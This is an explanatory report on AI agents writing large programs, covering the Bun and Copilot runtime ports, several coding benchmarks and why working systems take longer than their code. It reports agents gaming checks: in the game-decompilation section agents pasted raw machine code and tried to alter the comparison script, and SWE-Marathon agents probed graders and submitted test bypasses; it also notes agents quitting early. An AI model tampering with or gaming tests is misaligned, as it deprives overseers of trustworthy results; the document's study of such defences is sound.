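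Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published a list of objections, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the day after Sumner's account appeared. He says that Sumner relied on the tests to justify a million lines of unreviewed code, and asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests are good enough for that.

The 19 regressions partly support Kelley, since the tests missed them. But tests have less to prove in a port than Kelley suggests. They have to show that the new program does what the old one did, including any old bugs, while Rust's compiler checks for many of the memory errors that tests tend to miss, though it can't do this fully in the sections marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of the new code. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, because two agents reviewed each change and Sumner read a lot of the code himself, although no person checked all of it.

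Kelley's other objections are about whether Rust deserves the credit for Bun's improvements. They are reasonable, but they don't affect the 11-day figure. Sumner reports that the new version is 2% to 5% faster and attributes this to optimising the program's parts together, which Kelley says Zig had always supported. Kelley also argues that the team could have achieved much of the reduction in file size in Zig, and asks how long the new version takes to compile. Zig's own compiler, which is about as large as the old Bun, compiles in 16 seconds. Kelley, whose relationship with Bun had broken down well before the port, admits to having doubted that the technology could do it.

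Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that the team altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that no tests were skipped or deleted, but this leaves open whether some were changed. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* objects that the code is still Zig in style, with around 13,000 unsafe sections. Somebody will presumably have to check these, which could take much longer than the translation. Sumner chose the literal style on purpose and planned to improve the code gradually, and he notes that 78% of the unsafe sections are a single line. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering because it had a trial run, written rules and several layers of testing.

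The Rust version of Bun has worked well in real use so far. Anthropic put it into Claude Code, its coding agent, on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Sumner says Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, so the new Bun was running on ordinary users' machines.

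Bun 1.4, the first stable release for everyone, came out later in the summer, at least nine weeks after the merge. Before then, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun around the clock with automatically generated input. The release notes list more than 2,900 fixed issues and many new features, so the release contained far more than the 11-day port.

### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

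GitHub carried out a similarly sized port much more slowly. The Copilot runtime, the harness behind GitHub's AI coding assistant, runs the agent's sessions, tools and calls to the model. GitHub wanted other programs to be able to include the runtime directly, which was difficult because it was written in TypeScript and needed a separate JavaScript system to run. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how agents rewrote it as 800,000 lines of Rust.

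GitHub's rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, nine times as long as the Bun port. Sumner had translated all of Bun at once because he thought a gradual rewrite would fill the code with temporary connections. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub added its new code gradually, in 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. In the meantime, a software bridge let the new Rust code work with the old TypeScript code.

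*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub released 135 versions of the runtime during those weeks, so it never had to switch everything over on a single day. The port took 14.5 weeks but only about three weeks of Toub's own time, so its length probably reflects GitHub's caution more than the speed of its agents.

Stephen Toub drove the port, but teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, therefore finds that GitHub's advertising, which credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", is true only in a narrow sense. No human read all 800,000 lines. Toub estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

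GitHub measured the new runtime at 3 to 6 times the speed of the old one when it runs as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times when another program includes it directly. Direct inclusion was the main reason for the port, but it was still optional in early October.

### New products and a prototype operating system

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI started an empty project with a rule that AI agents would write all the code. Five months later, by OpenAI's account, the product had about a million lines, including tests and documentation, and hundreds of people inside the company were using it. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. The engineers described what they wanted, built tools that let the agents check their own work, and decided what to do next. OpenAI estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

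The agents tended to copy whatever patterns they found in the existing code, including bad ones. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the results. They later wrote down their standards and had agents regularly search for violations.

This project produced about 6,700 lines a day, roughly the same rate as the C compiler and the Copilot port and about a tenth of the Bun port's rate. The engineers had no existing program to copy, so they had to work out what the product should do as they built it. More agents might not have helped much with that.

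Anthropic's prototype operating system, from November 2026, is at the opposite extreme, with more than 1,000 subagents building it in eight days. If all had worked the whole time, they would have put in over 8,000 agent-days, compared with about 700 for Bun at its peak staffing. The true figure may be much lower, because a coordinating agent can start a subagent for one short job and then close it.

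A prototype operating system can also be far simpler than a complete one. It might start up and run a few programs on one type of machine, whereas Linux has to work with a huge variety of hardware. The eight-day build is therefore good evidence that a very large group of agents can work on one system, but weak evidence about how long it would take to replace Linux.

### Ports, replicas and new designs

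During a port, an agent can answer most of its questions by consulting the old program. If it doesn't know what Bun should do with a damaged file, it can read the Zig code or run the old version. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents for this reason, and that new products are harder because nobody can check in advance how an interface should feel or whether a feature should exist. Agents are still likely to miss behaviour that the old program doesn't make explicit, as they did when a necessary step in Bun sat inside a debugging check.

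Agents building a replica have a less complete guide. The C compiler's agents had GCC and large test suites, but the tests covered only some of the programs people write in C, and Lattner found that the agents had designed the compiler to pass the tests. FastRender's agents could follow public web standards and compare how pages looked in FastRender and in other browsers. Such comparisons would reveal a missing picture but not badly organised code.

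Paul Dix, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thinks people make too much of Bun's advantage in having an old version to compare with. He thinks AI can keep refining a complicated program until it works, provided that people build a way to verify it and give proper direction. He may well be right, but Bun already had 60,000 tests that people had built up over years, and the 11 days don't include that work. A company making a new type of product would have to write its own tests before or during development.

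Some projects took months even with an old program to work from. Shopify's Shop app took six engineers 12 weeks to rebuild, and X's new web app took just under six months with help from agents. Those teams may have changed more of the original program or relied less on agents. The models also improved during the year. Opus 4.6 wrote the C compiler in February and an early version of Fable 5 ported Bun in May, which partly explains the difference in speed between those two projects.

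All these companies except Shopify sell AI models or coding tools, and all of them chose which projects to publish. They have little reason to write about failed projects, and outsiders don't know how many there were, so we can't tell from the published times how often a similar project would succeed. The times are more reliable as evidence of what skilled people can achieve with a suitable project. Public code also helps, because it let Lattner examine the compiler himself and Terzian criticise FastRender's design in detail.

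| Project | What the agents started from | Agents | Calendar time | Lines of code | Human role | Result and known defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | C language, test suites, GCC as oracle | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 | One researcher built the harness and tests | Builds Linux; inefficient output, needs GCC for some steps |
| FastRender browser (Cursor) | Web standards, some existing components | Hundreds or more | About 6 days for the main run, a few weeks in all | Over 1 million | One engineer directed the project | Displays some websites; many bugs, poor design |
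| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | Existing engine and tests | — | 2 weeks | 25,000 | One developer directed each step | Identical output required |
| Bun (Anthropic) | 535,496 lines of Zig and a large test suite | 64 | 11 days to merge, at least 9 more weeks to stable release | About 780,000 | One engineer watched and corrected the process | In wide use; 19 known regressions, all fixed |
| Copilot runtime (GitHub) | Existing TypeScript version | — | 14.5 weeks | Over 800,000 | One engineer led, teammates reviewed | Released in stages; fastest mode still optional in October |
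| Internal product (OpenAI) | Empty project | — | 5 months | About 1 million | Three to seven engineers, no hand-written code | In use inside OpenAI; needed regular clean-up |
| Operating system (Anthropic) | — | Over 1,000 | 8 days | — | — | Prototype |

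## How large a program can AI complete alone under test conditions?

Companies rarely publish their failures, but benchmark results include them because the tasks and scoring rule are fixed before any AI attempts them. In three benchmarks from 2026, AI agents had to write whole programs without human help. In one, an AI passed all but one of the tests for rebuilding a 16,000-line program. No model in the first round of results rebuilt any of the largest programs.

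### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI released with METR in June 2026, tests whether an AI can rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics toolkits, interpreters and compression tools. All run from the command line, where a user types an instruction and gets text back.

The AI receives the program's documentation, some example tests and execute-only access to the original, so it can run the program on any input and see the output but can't open the file to find out how it works. It has no internet access. An AI working on MirrorCode has to design the program's structure itself, whereas Bun's agents could translate the old code file by file.

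Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version must match the original's output exactly on all of them. The AI can run most of the tests as it works, but 34% on average stay hidden until the end, so it can't pass by storing a table of correct answers. Epoch AI scores the result on a system without the original program, so the new version can't call it.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate in the first results, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the smallest programs, but none rebuilt any of the large ones. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, which can still mean 100 wrong outputs on a program with 1,000 tests.

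Epoch AI estimates that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. AI companies have released much stronger models since June, so the best AI now would probably score well above 56%.

The best-documented attempt is Opus 4.7's copy of gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The AI took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would make the AI 24 to 204 times as fast in calendar time, or 6 to 49 times as fast if we count only a person's working hours. (The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for date annotations, so under the strict rule they count as failures.)

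Epoch AI's figure for the human time is an estimate, but a much more cautious one than COCOMO's. For 16,000 lines, COCOMO gives about 44 person-months, at least 11 times as much. Gotree is only about a sixth the size of the smallest system that counts as large in this report.

In the longest run, an AI worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, which cost $2,600. The run presumably failed, since no model solved a large program. Epoch AI now limits each attempt on its public leaderboard to seven days and 10 billion tokens. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and covers the other 15 in two programming languages each, so its scores won't be comparable with the original scores.

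All but three of the programs are public, and the models had probably seen much of their code in training, so Epoch AI checked for signs that they had memorised it. The models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the successes.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raises a different objection, that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions, which an AI can write one at a time with little thought about the overall design. This seems partly right, since a toolkit with 40 commands is easier to divide than a database, where a change to how data is stored can affect almost everything else. But plenty of large software is also made of many similar parts, and the result is still informative about that kind of software.

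### ProgramBench

The same leading model did much worse on a second benchmark. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) also gave AI agents a working program and its documentation but no source code or internet access. Its 200 programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines, with a median of 8,635. They include the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.

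None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

| | MirrorCode (first results) | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the AI can run as it works | About two thirds | None |
| Time limit per attempt | None | 6 hours |
| Other limit | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs | 1,000 steps |
| Programs fully rebuilt by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

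Opus 4.7 also did much less work on ProgramBench. It made an average of 93 calls per program, far below the limit, and spent $3.81, compared with $251 on gotree. More effort might have helped, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 475 calls per program and still had fewer near-complete results. The lack of visible tests is probably a bigger reason for the low scores. An agent could run the original program and compare outputs, but it had to come up with the comparisons itself and got no list of failures to work through.

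An AI's copy of a program could get a perfect score on ProgramBench and still be incomplete. The tests for the PHP interpreter run only about 62% of the original's lines, so an AI could leave out some rarely used features without failing a test. The PHP developers' own tests cover only slightly more, about 65%.

### SWE-Marathon

The 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are more varied than rebuilding command-line programs. One is to translate Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, from the language Go into Rust. Others are to build a C compiler, a working imitation of the chat service Slack, and a small language model that reaches a set level of accuracy. Desai and colleagues estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours.

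Most tasks come with some tests that the agent can run freely, but stricter hidden checks decide the final result. For several of the product imitations, a separate AI agent also operates the finished program through its interface. The program then gets the lower of its two scores, so it scores poorly if its interface is broken, even if its calculations are correct.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, giving each combination five attempts at each task, or 1,300 attempts in all. No combination succeeded more than 30% of the time. Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a later score of 24% for Claude Fable 5, which put it second of 11 models in June.

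An agent gets between 2 and 10 hours per task, so it has to complete a 400-hour one at least 40 times as fast as an expert. Anthropic's 16 agents, by comparison, had two weeks to write their C compiler. But lack of time doesn't explain all the failures. Agents often declared a task impossible, stopped too early or failed to check their own work properly, and in about one attempt in seven they tried to cheat.

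Scores on a related benchmark, FrontierSWE, are much higher. Doroshenko lists Fable 5 at 90% on the first version of FrontierSWE in the same month that the model scored 24% on SWE-Marathon. A second version came out later in the year, and by November Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on it, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Both benchmarks consist of long engineering tasks, but scores depend so much on the choice of tasks and the scoring rule that we can't infer from a single score how large a program AI can write.

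### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which an AI succeeds half the time. When METR timed people on the tasks, it paid them extra for speed or success. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, according to a blog post, *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The geometric mean of four and nine hours, for example, is six hours. People who gave up or ran out of time don't count, so the published times may be too short for tasks that many people failed.

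GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a time horizon of two seconds. From then until 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, according to METR figures posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Had the seven-month trend continued, the longest horizon would have reached 12 hours around the start of 2027. It reached 12 hours sooner, in 2026, according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

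Twelve hours is already close to the longest horizon METR's tasks can measure. The horizon is the task length at which an AI fails half the time, and if the AI passes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

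The human times for long tasks are uncertain too. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to unusual machine-learning problems and estimates a time horizon of 14.5 hours for GPT-5, more than six times METR's figure. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 38 hours, with a plausible range of 22 to 62. The growth rates differ less than the horizons do, with the WeirdML horizon doubling about every five months.

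Doubling the time horizon may also require more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes it risky to extend the trend to tasks that take months, which nobody has measured.

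AI seems to have a much shorter time horizon on real work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. A METR-style curve fitted to those two figures would reach 50% at a little over two hours.

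*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The first claim is convincing, because benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark. The evidence for the second is more mixed. In OpenAI's data, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March, and the rate on longer tasks rose from 13%. However, OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so these figures don't track a fixed set of tasks.

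### From half the time to nine times in ten

An AI with a long time horizon can still be unreliable on fairly short tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR's formula can be used to estimate horizons at other success rates. On its logarithmic scale, the step from 50% to 90% is about 1.6 times the step from 50% to 80%, which gives GPT-5 a 90% horizon of about nine minutes. An AI with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 90% horizon of about 40 to 80 minutes if its 80% horizon were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. These figures are rough because Fithian's results show that the formula fits shorter tasks poorly.

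High reliability matters in a large system because many parts have to work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time. It gets all four right only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If a system of 100,000 lines were made of 100 independent parts, an agent that got each part right 90% of the time would have about one chance in 38,000 of getting them all right.

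In practice, agents can test each part and try again if it fails. The table gives the chance that all 100 parts are correct if the agent keeps trying until each part passes its tests.

| Chance that one attempt at a part is correct | No second attempts | Tests catch every faulty part | Tests catch 90% of faulty parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero | 100% | 0.007% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 100% | 33% |
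| 99% | 37% | 100% | 90% |

With perfect tests, an agent that succeeds half the time can build the whole system in about two attempts per part. This helps explain how unreliable agents could port Bun in 11 days. If the tests miss one faulty part in ten, the same agent will almost certainly deliver a system with a fault, and one that succeeds 99% of the time will still do so in one case out of ten.

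The table is also based on the assumption that the parts don't affect one another. In Peng and colleagues' SWE-Milestone experiment, agents completed about 80% or more of the stages of a software project when each stage started from a correct version of the code. When they had to continue from their own earlier work, the best score was 38%. On scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, the same agent's score fell from 93% to 21%.

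Some of this drop occurs simply because errors accumulate. To distinguish that from other causes, Peng and colleagues propose multiplying an agent's success rates on the individual stages and comparing the product with its success rate on the whole job. If the agent in their four-repair example completed all four only 10% of the time, instead of the expected 41%, something about the longer job would be making each repair harder. For example, the agent might have lost track of its goal or damaged code that a later repair depended on.

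ChainSWE, an experiment in which agents fixed a series of bugs in the same program, supports the second explanation. The agents fixed 59% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 37% when they worked on code containing their own earlier changes. In one set of runs, nearly half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix when starting from correct code. Testing each part separately would not be enough to prevent this, because a change can pass its own tests and still make the next job harder.

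### Unclear requirements, new designs and maintenance

In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, the original program determines what the new one should do. By contrast, a customer who orders a new booking system may not know what should happen when two people reserve the last room at the same moment, or even think to ask. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark based on open-source maintainers' standards, reports that models still struggle to work out what users want and to respect unstated constraints.

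Work inside a company often lacks a precise specification. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Some of the tasks did not involve programming, so the results are better evidence about working without a precise specification than about writing large programs.

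The benchmarks also provide little evidence of how well AI can design new software. An AI that rebuilds SQLite can choose its own structure for the code, but SQLite's developers have already decided which features a small database needs. SWE-Marathon's product tasks involve imitating existing products too.

ProgramBench's largest omission is maintenance. The median program in the benchmark is 7.9 years old and has had 646 recorded changes from 22 contributors, but an AI only has to reproduce the program's present behaviour once. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put most of a program in a single file with long functions. This does not matter on a test that ends when the program runs, but it could make later changes much harder.

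## Why does a working system take longer than writing its code?

The agents that ported Bun from Zig to Rust translated its files in about two of the project's 11 days and spent most of the other nine on repairs and tests. Even with instant translation, the project would have taken about nine days, making it only about 1.2 times as fast.

Amdahl's law generalises this calculation. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, but it applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not:

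overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. For Bun, p is 2/11. Translating ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 1.20, and translating infinitely fast gives 1.22, so speeding up translation more than tenfold adds almost nothing.

How long the project took also depends on what counts as its end. Bun's first stable release came at least nine weeks after the merge and at least 74 days after the start.

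| Work that becomes instant | Speed-up to the merge | Speed-up to the stable release (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the files (2 days) | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| Everything except the tests on all six platforms (8 days) | 3.7 | 1.12 |
| The whole port (11 days) | No limit | 1.17 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because the team also used those nine weeks for fixes and features unrelated to the port.

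Dividing the port into stages hides the code that agents wrote for repairs after the translation, which a faster model would also have sped up. Based on the number of tokens, 64 agents writing at the same time would have needed about 44 of the port's 264 hours to write all the code. Removing those 44 hours also gives a speed-up of 1.2. The true gain would be larger, because the agents were not all writing at once, so the writing was spread over more than 44 hours.

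Programmers knew long before AI that coding is a small part of the job. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave a rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that planning takes a third of the schedule, coding a sixth and testing half. By that rule, instant coding would make a project only 1.2 times as fast. To speed it up much more, AI would also have to shorten planning and testing.

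### Deciding what to build

Planning the Bun port took only about three hours, but a new product has no existing program that defines what it should do. Suppose a clinic wants a booking system. AI could build three versions overnight, and the receptionists could try all of them instead of discussing a written description. But they might need two weeks of real appointments to notice that none of the versions lets a parent book two children together, and faster coding wouldn't shorten those two weeks.

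Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says that models are poor at predicting the long-term consequences of their changes, so people have to step in. This matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how a program stores its data.

### Compiling, testing and combining the work

After Bun compiled, the agents had to run its tests to see whether a repair worked. Sumner counts 135 test runs in the roughly six days before the merge, or about one an hour. The Linux tests ran in 60 parallel groups and the Windows tests in eight. More machines could have shortened each run, but not below the time the slowest test took, and a few of Bun's tests can take more than a minute.

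The last few faults took a disproportionate share of the time. When only 23 test files were still failing, getting everything to pass on Linux took another day and a half. Extra agents help less as the list of failures gets shorter.

Combining the agents' work caused a different delay. The old Bun compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted to split the new one into about 100 parts so that it would compile faster. Many of these parts depended on each other in a circle, which Rust does not allow. Agents first had to work out where the interdependent code belonged and move it. Only then did the 16,000 compiler errors appear, which 64 agents could divide among themselves.

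AI can shorten these stages indirectly, although writing code ten times as fast does not make it compile any faster. For example, AI can speed up slow tests, or predict which tests a change is likely to break and run those first.

### Do Brooks's arguments hold for agents?

Brooks's best-known claim is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He gave three reasons: someone has to divide the work again, experienced staff have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 64 people form 2,016 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500.

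Adding an agent to a project takes much less time than adding a person, because the agent can read the project's notes in minutes and no other agent has to stop working to help it. However, agents have to keep rereading what they have already seen. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues found that the models wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens, and most of the rest was earlier material that the harness sent again at every step.

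Agents can coordinate through shared files instead of talking in pairs, but those files have to contain the right information. *Prove2Me* (2026), from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, describes Anthropic's agents trying to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a proof-checking language. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. DAPLab built a platform that breaks a large theorem into small tasks and keeps a shared map of their dependencies, and the agents used it to finish in 11 days.

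The remaining problem is dividing the work. When all 16 agents building the C compiler hit the same bug, they were no better than one agent until Carlini found a way to split the search among them. Adding agents to a late project should therefore help if there are separate tasks for them to do, but otherwise it may do nothing or some harm.

Brooks made a second argument, closer to Amdahl's, in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He separated the essential difficulty of software, which is working out the concepts and rules that make up a program, from the accidental difficulty of expressing them in a form that a computer can run. He reasoned that eliminating accidental work could make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up more than nine tenths of all effort. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

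The Bun port is consistent with Brooks's argument. The agents changed the language and kept nearly all the concepts, so the difficulty was almost entirely accidental, and the port took about a thirty-third of the year that Sumner estimated three engineers would need. OpenAI's internal product, which had no earlier version, took about a tenth of the time by the company's own estimate. But Brooks had in mind tools that help a person write down a design, and agents now do some of the designing too. In MirrorCode, they had to design each program's structure themselves. Essential difficulty therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on AI, though AI has made less progress on it.

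### Building tests and working against them

Agents do best on software that they can check themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explains why in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering). The AI first writes a set of tests, then repeatedly changes the program, runs the tests and fixes what failed until the budget runs out. A bad decision wastes time but seldom ruins the project, because later tests usually expose it. Several agents can also write separate sets of tests, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't affect every set.

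AI benefits in two ways when a task is easy to check. An AI company can train its models on such tasks, because a computer can mark the answers, and the trained model can check its own work as it goes. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is larger. He sees a big drop in performance from tasks the AI can check itself to tasks only its trainers can check, and a smaller drop from those to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

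In March 2026, he guessed that AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked tasks that need no new ideas was between a month and several years, roughly 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks. He thought its 90% horizon was much shorter. He had given agents two programming projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work. One of the programs rivalled or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code was poor, and the agents tended to stop early unless he reminded them to continue.

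Suppose a program has n faults and each repair creates, on average, r new ones that the tests catch. If r is below 1, the agents need n / (1 − r) repairs in total. Clearing 16,000 faults would take 20,000 repairs if r is 0.2 and 160,000 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the agents never finish, however fast they write. The C compiler may have been close to that point at the end of its development, when new features and repairs often broke things that had worked.

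Imperfect tests do the most damage on hard tasks. If tests miss 10% of wrong solutions and the AI keeps trying until one passes, about 9% of accepted solutions will be wrong when half its attempts are correct. That share rises to about two thirds when only one attempt in twenty is correct.

Greenblatt notes that some software, including distributed systems and programs that rely on intricate algorithms, is hard to build by repeated correction even with good tests. He also finds that AI has poor judgement in many areas, and that its judgement is improving more slowly than its general ability as an agent.

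### The rebuilding of a 2009 shooter

The programmer Maurice Heumann learned how much depends on the check when he used AI agents to decompile the 2009 shooting game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Players receive only the executable, which is machine code compiled from the original source code. Decompiling it means working backwards to source code that people can read. The project took three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

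Heumann began with three agents that wrote C++ and one that reviewed it. The agents studied the machine code through IDA, a standard program for such work. After a month, they had produced a lot of very readable code that did the wrong thing. They had mistaken the types and layout of data, left out some of the game's logic and invented other logic. They had also redesigned parts of the program for no reason, which made one common operation orders of magnitude slower.

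The reviewing agent hadn't stopped any of this, because it had no objective standard for accepting or rejecting code. The other agents justified their changes in comments, which persuaded the reviewer. Heumann later removed all comments from the code, which helped a lot. He also tried to save the first four weeks of work, but this took longer than starting again would have.

For the second attempt, he replaced the reviewer's opinion with an automatic check. The team compiled the new code with the compiler the game's developers had used, and a script compared each function with the original, byte by byte. The script ignored differences in memory addresses, which change whenever code moves, but it checked that each address led to the right place. A function that matches behaves exactly like the original, including its bugs.

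The agents immediately tried to get around the check. Some pasted machine instructions into the C++ code, which produced the right bytes without recovering any source. Others tried to change the script so it would skip their functions. Heumann banned these shortcuts and stored a digital fingerprint of the script where the agents couldn't change it, so any tampering would show up.

With the new check, even cheaper models that had previously produced terrible code became useful, and 17 agents were working at once by the end of September. Almost two months later, the new code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann believes the other 16% are also correct, which is possible because different machine code can do the same thing. He reports that the game runs flawlessly, but outsiders can't check this because he is keeping the code private for copyright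 reasons.

AI review can be useful, even though Heumann's reviewer failed. Bun's reviewers caught real bugs, but they had the old program to compare with, and a compiler and a large test suite also checked the code.

### How often agents game the tests

Heumann's experience was not unusual. Desai and colleagues searched the records of all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs for cheating. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent did something that looked like the start of an exploit, such as probing the program that graded its work. In 10.2%, it submitted a solution designed to bypass the tests.

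GPT-5.5 submitted such a solution in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Long tasks therefore don't inevitably lead to cheating, and better training may be able to reduce it a great deal.

None of the 132 bypasses the researchers identified earned a passing score, but only because the researchers had put a lot of work into the defences. Before accepting a task, they had an agent try to cheat on it, and they rewrote the task if the agent succeeded. A company building its own product would need similar precautions, and a count of lines or tokens doesn't include the time they take. The researchers warn that they could have missed cheating that left no trace.

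Honest mistakes in checking were even more common. In 524 of the 526 failures that the researchers studied closely, the agent showed signs of weak checking, and better tests of its own could plausibly have revealed the fault.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass every test and still not be good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. In 2025, METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but METR reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that a maintainer could have accepted unchanged. Those that passed the tests still needed about 26 minutes of human work on average, roughly a third of the time the original developers took to do the tasks from scratch. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation.

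A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers don't always agree with one another, and these four approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. After allowing for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some broke other code or failed to solve the problem, while others only had poor style. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025.

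For current models, the best evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition first released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The scoring covers correctness, style, test quality and whether the change sticks to its purpose. A solution that fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential gets zero, and the others get a weighted score. A model's average score is therefore not the percentage of its changes that a maintainer would accept.

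The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the first version and Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%. By October, several models scored around 50% on version 1.1, and Cognition replaced it with version 2.0, which has stricter standards and larger tasks.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
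| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

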